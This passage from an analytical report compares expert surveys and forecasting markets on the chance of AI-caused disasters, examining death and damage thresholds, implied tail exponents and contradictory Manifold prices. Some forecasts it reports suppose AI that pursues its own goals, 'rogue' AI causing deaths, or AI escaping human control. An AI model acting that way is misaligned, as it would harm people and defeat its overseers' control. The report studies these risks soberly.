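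Forecasters should therefore allow for very large errors in any rate that comes from a model alone. The government study's estimate was 50 times lower than the insurers'. If the rate for biological misuse in the three-domain example were too low by the same factor, correcting it would raise the chance that biological misuse causes the first $1 billion disaster from 1% to 40%.

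## What expert panels and forecasting platforms predict

Calculated rates can be wrong by a factor of 50, as the early nuclear estimates were, so it makes sense to check them against what well-informed people expect. Since the autumn of 2025, two large expert panels and two public forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold, have estimated the probability of AI disasters. Their estimates for the next five or six years range from 16% to 80%, largely because they define a disaster differently. Some forecasts contradict each other even after allowing for these differences.

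### The LEAP survey

In its LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to estimate the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 35% among members of the public.

Experts and superforecasters both estimated that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying these chances by the overall probabilities gives a forecast for each date.

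| By the end of | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' implied rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 16% | 18% | 3% a year |
| 2035 | 31% | 35% | 5% a year |
| 2050 | 62% | 70% | 4% a year |

The products are approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. They also assume that the answers about timing refer to events before 2051. Even so, they imply a flat rate of about one event every 25 years. Trout and colleagues' index of AI incidents nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, and if disasters of LEAP's size grew at a similar pace, the rate would rise steeply. The forecasters may expect safeguards to keep up with the growing use of AI, or they may not have considered how the rate would change over time.

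Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or from people deliberately weaponizing AI. This ranking doesn't show how far ahead the leading causes are.

This order is surprising because lethal accidents meet LEAP's definition far more easily than financial losses do. In the earlier example with invented rates, cyberattacks had only a 4% chance of meeting LEAP's criteria before a transport accident did. Forecasters who named infrastructure or cyberattacks must therefore expect either a very large financial loss or at least 50 deaths.

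An event could qualify more easily through deaths. When a winter storm cut off power across Texas in February 2021, the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. An AI error that caused a similar blackout would qualify by a wide margin. A cyberattack on hospitals could also kill 50 people, but the deaths would be scattered among patients who were already ill, and investigators might never agree on a number. Some forecasters may also have paid little attention to the threshold and named the domains where they expect the most trouble from AI in general.

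Military systems can easily cause a severe enough event, since a single air strike can kill 50 people. It is harder to show that AI drove the event, as with the strike on the Iranian school. The low ranking of deliberate weaponization fits the historical record. Biological attacks have killed few people in peacetime, and epidemics overtake ordinary terrorism only at a threshold of about a thousand deaths.

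The institute also asked about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of such a catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
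|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Some forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything on this scale could happen. This conflicts with the assumption of constant rates, because the chance of the largest events would then depend on how governments respond to the first serious one.

The survey closed before the Australian government learned of the breach of its Medicare portal, and more than four months before the Binance theft. Both would probably have made the forecasters even more inclined to predict a cyberattack, though neither came near LEAP's threshold.

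### The MIT and Queensland panel

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts from 37 countries. According to MIT, the experts included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers, government policymakers and people who manage AI risks at large companies. Each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to qualify.

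The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the following results for the five risks with the highest average severity. The results assume that companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks.

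| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average chance of reaching each of the three lower levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 3.49 | 75.8% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 3.49 | 76.0% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 3.47 | 76.3% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 3.49 | 77.5% |
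| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 3.44 | 77.1% |

The intervals reflect only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group could be from the truth. The intervals for the top two risks overlap almost completely, so the half-point gap between their averages is too small to rank one above the other.

The last column follows from the average severity. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average equals 1 plus the chance of reaching each level above the lowest:

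average severity = 1 + P(at least minor) + P(at least substantial) + P(at least severe) + P(catastrophic)

For dangerous capabilities, the three middle terms must add up to 3.49 − 1 − 0.215 = 2.275, an average of 75.8% each. For competitive dynamics, they add up to 2.324. Competitive dynamics must therefore have a higher probability than dangerous capabilities at one or more of the lower levels, although its probability is five points lower at the catastrophic level. False information, which has the lowest chance of catastrophe in the table, also has a higher probability than dangerous capabilities at a lower level.

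The chance of reaching a level of harm cannot rise as that level rises, so the same sums set minimum values. The experts gave dangerous capabilities at least a 64% chance of substantial harm or worse, and at least a 28% chance of severe harm or worse. For false information, the minimums are 66% and 31%.

These changes in rank are small. At the lower levels the five risks are less than two percentage points apart on average, which is well within the noise of a survey like this. At the catastrophic level they are nearly nine points apart. The experts thought all five were likely to do moderate harm and disagreed mainly about extreme harm. They also gave AI that pursues its own goals, a risk outside the table, about a 17% chance of catastrophe. That is higher than the chance they gave false information, but AI that pursues its own goals did not make the top five for average severity.

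The panel's categories are hard to use for predicting the first disaster. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers race each other and release unsafe systems as a result, which is a cause of accidents in every domain. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines biological attacks with attacks on computers, the two domains a forecaster most needs to separate at high thresholds. It also overlaps with "dangerous capabilities", since an AI system that helped someone make a pathogen could fall under either.

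Because the risks overlap, it is wrong to combine their probabilities. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they all involved the same few scenarios, it could be little more than 21%. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

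All 272 experts, whatever their field, also named up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Overreliance and unsafe use of AI, which includes people becoming dependent on chatbots, ranked 8th in this list but 20th by severity.

Frequency may explain part of that gap. An expert who reads every month about another user harmed by a chatbot has good reason both to be concerned and to doubt that chatbots will cause a mass-casualty event. The two lists also come from different people, since only the 111 specialists in overreliance were eligible to rate its severity, while everyone could name it as a concern.

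The panel rated the risks again, assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. Its estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics. Environmental harm then tied for the highest rating at 12%, though only 34 experts rated it. Almost no recorded AI incident has done serious environmental damage, so these experts are unlikely to have based their ratings on past accidents. One comment about environmental harm concerned the continuing energy use of large models and data centres.

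### Why the two panels disagree

LEAP's experts implied a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. For a single category of risk, the MIT and Queensland panel gave a chance of more than 20% by 2030 of harm that kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion. The cost thresholds are almost identical, but the panel's death threshold is 20,000 times as high. Any accident that met either of the panel's numerical thresholds would also meet LEAP's, so a consistent forecaster could not consider the panel's outcome more likely than LEAP's.

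The most important reason is probably that the MIT and Queensland experts were not forecasting single accidents. According to MIT FutureTech, the question asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over five years, which allows an expert to add up many small harms. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as "an event", which is how most readers would understand it, but the question did not require the harm to come from a single event.

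The experts' comments confirm that some of them added harms together. One expected biased decisions in hiring, insurance and lending to cost more than $2 billion a year. Another suggested summing companies' losses from poor AI performance across the global economy. The researchers had first planned to start the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a trial because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

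Adding up losses makes the $100 billion criterion much easier to meet, which makes a 21% chance look low. LEAP's median expert expected that, if AI improves slowly, the cybercrime losses victims report to the FBI would rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Linear interpolation between those years gives a total of $171 billion from 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for 59% of that, AI-enabled crime would pass $100 billion without a single large attack. With rapid progress, the total would be about $242 billion, and AI's share would need to be only 42%.

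Counting intangible harms lowered the threshold further. A permanent worldwide authoritarian regime or a global loss of privacy also counts as catastrophic, even if nobody dies. This matters a great deal for power centralization but probably less for weapons and cyberattacks, where most people would think first of deaths and damage.

The panels also summarise their members' answers differently. LEAP reports medians, while the MIT and Queensland study reports means, which a few very high answers can pull upwards. A forecast by Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, shows how much this matters. Six members gave 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35% for an AI calamity, and one of them reasoned in terms of a million deaths within ten years. The median is 13% and the mean is 17%. Samotsvety published 9.7%, which matches the geometric mean of the odds. If the MIT and Queensland answers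 were equally skewed, a mean of 21% would correspond to a median of about 16%. The choice of average therefore explains a few percentage points, but cannot by itself explain why a much higher threshold has a higher probability.

Selection may have raised the Delphi figures too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that experts who volunteer for such a study may worry more than others, especially about their own field. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability that an AI disaster would kill about 800 million people by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, with generalist forecasters at the low end and AI experts at the high end. But LEAP's superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than its experts at the 50-death threshold, so experts seem to be more pessimistic only about the most extreme AI accidents.

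LEAP's figure therefore deserves more weight in a forecast of the first single disaster. The MIT and Queensland results are more useful for estimating total harm, but even then their probabilities are hard to interpret because they combine deaths, money and political change.

### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus combines the predictions of volunteers. Manifold users bet play money on whether an event will happen, and the price of a share that pays out if it does serves as the estimated probability. The latest forecasts and prices available for the main questions date from about October 2025, so they are more than a year old.

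The Metaculus page for the infrastructure question by dschwarz and will_aldred also listed forecasts for the site's two questions about AI malfunctions. On the question with the lower threshold, 141 forecasters gave an 80% chance of an event causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. Forty-one forecasters gave a 40% chance on the other question, which set the threshold at 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Samotsvety had recorded a 25% forecast for that question a year earlier.

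Manifold traders gave a year-by-year forecast for a single incident that costs $1 billion or 100 lives.

| By the end of | Probability | Chance in that year if it has not happened before |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8% | – |
| 2026 | 25% | 18% |
| 2027 | 45% | 27% |
| 2028 | 54% | 16% |
| 2029 | 62% | 17% |
| 2030 | 71% | 24% |

The yearly chance stays near 20%. Another year at that rate would bring the total to 77% by the end of 2031, close to Metaculus's 80%, although the sites have different users and slightly different rules. This agreement is some evidence that the figure reflects more than the habits of one site's users, but people who use one site often look at the other.

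The Binance theft probably does not meet Manifold's rules. If 2026 ends without a qualifying event, the traders' prices imply that the chance of one by 2030 should fall from 71% to (71 − 25)/75, or 61%. Someone who thinks AI systems have become more dangerous during the year could reasonably raise the estimate back to 71%.

Anyone who accepts both Manifold's 71% for a $1 billion incident by 2030 and LEAP's 16% by 2031 must attribute at least 55 of Manifold's 71 percentage points to incidents too small for LEAP, with fewer than 50 deaths and less than $100 billion of damage. Since Manifold counts each death as $10 million, such an incident would have to do more than $500 million of other damage to reach $1 billion. Events that do that much damage and kill few people are mostly cyberattacks, software failures and financial accidents. The forecasts therefore point to those domains at the $1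 billion threshold, even though neither group had to name one.

The larger Metaculus question cannot be reconciled with LEAP in this way. It requires at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in costs, compared with LEAP's 50 deaths or $100 billion, and it also requires a malfunction. Its probability should therefore be lower than LEAP's for the same period, but it is 40% and LEAP's is 16%, so the two groups disagree about the risk itself. LEAP's figure deserves more weight because its respondents include more people with relevant knowledge or a tested record, and they answered eight months later.

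Fewer questions cover single domains. Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a significant blackout in the United States before 2028. That is a rate of about 0.05 a year, compared with 0.26 a year for the smaller malfunction question. If we generously assume that every such blackout would meet the $1 billion criterion and count as a malfunction, this route would have about a 20% chance of producing the first qualifying event.

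The closest forecast for biology is listed beside Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023). It gives a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic will have infected a billion people by five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The blackout question covers a different period and uses a different measure, so we can't rank the domains by comparing the two forecasts.

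Metaculus has little track record on AI disasters. Its users gave a 1% chance that people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion to an AI cyberattack before 2025, and close to 0% that attackers would make important use of language models in a major cyberattack by the same date. Both questions resolved "no". A person who thinks AI disasters are impossible would have done just as well, so these results do not test whether 80% is a good estimate for 2032.

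Removing the single-event rule changes the likely domains again. Traders on a Manifold market gave a 73% chance in February 2026 that people would blame AI for 1,000 or more deaths by the end of 2035. Its creator ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars can count toward the total as they accumulate over the years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. One trader who bet on "yes" linked to an article about AI weapons in Ukraine. Cars and weapons are strong candidates under this rule because they can kill people steadily without any single event that would count as a disaster under other rules.

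### The tail exponents implied by forecasts

Two probabilities for different thresholds contain an estimate of the tail exponent, α, whether or not the forecasters thought about one. If disasters follow a Poisson process, a probability p of at least one event corresponds to an expected number of −ln(1 − p). For Metaculus's smaller question this is −ln(0.2) = 1.61 events before 2032, and for the larger one it is −ln(0.6) = 0.51. The exponent is then

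α = ln(1.61 / 0.51) / ln(u₂ / u₁)

where u₁ and u₂ are the lower and higher thresholds. The deaths criterion rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, which gives an α of 0.50. The money criterion rises 200-fold, which gives 0.22. Each figure assumes that all qualifying events qualify by that criterion. Dividing 80% by 40% directly would give exponents of only 0.30 and 0.13, because a probability cannot exceed 100% even when forecasters expect several events.

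Both exponents imply a heavier tail than most of the historical records show. The next table shows what share of events at the lower Metaculus threshold would also reach the higher one if AI disasters had the same tail as an older danger. The last column shows the forecast for the higher threshold that would then be consistent with the 80% forecast for the lower one.

| Tail borrowed from | α | Share that also reach the higher threshold | Implied chance at the higher threshold before 2032 |
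|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks (deaths) | 1.4 | 4% | 6% |
| Nuclear accidents (dollars) | 0.55 | 5% | 8% |
| Cyber losses (dollars) | 0.5 | 7% | 11% |
| Epidemics (deaths) | 0.62 | 24% | 32% |
| Metaculus forecasts | 0.50 deaths or 0.22 dollars | 32% | 40% |

Only epidemics come close to matching Metaculus. Most of Malavasi and colleagues' estimates for cyber losses are 0.5 or lower, so the tail could be heavier than 0.5 implies, but it would have to be far heavier to match Metaculus.

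The figures are also unstable. If the forecast for the larger question were the 25% that Samotsvety recorded in 2024, and the forecast for the smaller one stayed at 80%, the exponents would be 0.75 for deaths and 0.32 for money. A change of 15 percentage points in a forecast by a few dozen people was therefore enough to make the implied tail heavier than that of epidemics rather than lighter.

Forecasters could also have produced these numbers without believing in a heavy tail. They might see a 40% chance that AI becomes so powerful before 2032 that disasters of every size are almost certain. In the other 60% of cases, AI would remain ordinary software, with a two-thirds chance of a $1 billion accident and almost no chance of a $200 billion one. The totals would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 80% for the $1 billion question and 40% for the $200 billion question. The tail in the ordinary case is thin,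 and the implied α reflects uncertainty about which case will occur, not the distribution of damage in either.

LEAP's answers for 2050 allow the same calculation over a much wider range, from 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people. The higher threshold is 16 million times the lower one. Experts gave a 62% chance at the lower threshold and, at the higher one, 1% with slow progress or 5% with rapid progress. If the 50-death criterion is the one that matters, the implied α is about 0.27 in the slow case and 0.18 in the rapid one. With an α of 0.62, as for epidemics, the chance at the higher threshold would be about 0.003%, roughly 300 times lower than the experts' 1%.

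No record of past disasters supports a single power law over such a range. The experts more likely have two separate risks in mind, accidents that resemble past ones and a small chance that AI escapes human control or makes a weapon that spreads worldwide. This view is defensible, but it makes an α of 0.2 or 0.3 unsuitable for estimating the risk of disasters of intermediate size. Applying those values to LEAP's figures anyway gives only a 1% to 3% chance that a single event will kill a million people by 2031. That is far below the MIT and Queensland panel's 21%, which supports the conclusion that the panel was counting other kinds of harm.

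The Manifold user scrooge mcduck created a series of markets with rising death tolls so that their prices would show how the probability of an AI disaster falls as its severity increases. In *scrooge mcduck's shortform*, he wrote that he expected AI deaths to follow some sort of power law, like deaths from plagues and wars, though perhaps a steeper or more sudden one. He contrasted this with the view that there will be a few deaths in self-driving cars and some hacking losses, and then everyone will die within a few years. He doubted that people who hold this view know enough to predict such a large departure from the usual pattern.

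A commenter on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* argues that in most futures where AI kills that many people, it kills everybody, and that a death toll of around half a billion is a narrower and less likely case. The exception he considers is a pandemic that someone engineers with the help of AI that is not yet superhuman. If he is right, the exceedance curve is almost flat between mass death and extinction, and its slight decline comes only from biological misuse.

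People who hold the two views differ much less about the first disaster than about the worst one. Both groups expect small AI accidents to continue and allow for an enormous disaster, but they disagree about whether a medium-sized one is likely to come in between. This disagreement matters to anyone who hopes, as some of LEAP's forecasters do, that a serious but survivable event will prompt governments to act.

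### Prices that contradict each other

Manifold traders once gave a 55% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029, and a 56% chance that one would kill at least 10,000. The second probability can't correctly be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

In a well-funded market, traders would quickly correct such a mistake. A trader could pay 55 for a share that pays 100 if at least 1,000 people die, and 44 for one that pays 100 if fewer than 10,000 do. At least one of them must pay out, so the trader would spend 99 and receive at least 100. But the guaranteed profit is only about 1%, in play money, and takes several years to arrive. Almost any other bet on the site offers a better return, so the contradiction can persist even if every trader notices it.

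Other contradictions come partly from wording. In April 2025, Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* stood at 18%, while Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* stood at 10% for the same period. The million-death market excludes wars and other cases where people make the decisions, which lowers its probability, but it also adds together deaths from separate incidents within a year, which raises its probability. These rules might explain the difference, but one market had nine traders and the other had three, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

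Traders can also give the same question different probabilities in different markets. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* gave 3% to the years up to 2030, 7% to the next five years and 5% to the five after that. This adds up to 15% by 2040, compared with 10% in the separate market ten months earlier. The 3% by 2030 is also lower than the 5% that traders gave to AI killing more than 5% of humanity before 2030, even though that toll is some 400 times as high. A pandemic designed by people with AI help might explain the difference, since it might count as AI killing people but not as rogue AI causing deaths.

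A market with several ranges avoids outright contradictions because its probabilities have to add up to 100%. In Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, traders bet on how much harm an AI system will do within any three-day period by 2027. They gave 64% to harm below 100 deaths or $100 million. They gave 5% to each of the three highest ranges: 1,000 to 10,000 deaths or $1 billion to $10 billion, 10,000 to 100,000 deaths or $10 billion to $100 billion, and more than 100,000 deaths or $100 billion.

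The implied α over the whole range is about 0.3. It falls from 0.44 between 100 and 1,000 deaths to 0.25 above that, so the tail gets heavier as the harm increases. The market had only three traders, and three equal prices in a row look more like numbers nobody has bothered to change than a considered judgement. The market's expected harm was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the 5% probability assigned to the top range. If one trader had cut that probability to 1%, the expected harm would have fallen by about three-quarters, but the chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion would have dropped only from 15% to 11%.

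Play-money prices deserve more weight at the $1 billion threshold, where the busiest market agrees with Metaculus, than at the million-death threshold, where a handful of people set them. Incentives are worst for questions about human extinction. As scrooge mcduck points out, nobody can collect a winning bet on extinction, so a trader who expects it has no reason to buy.
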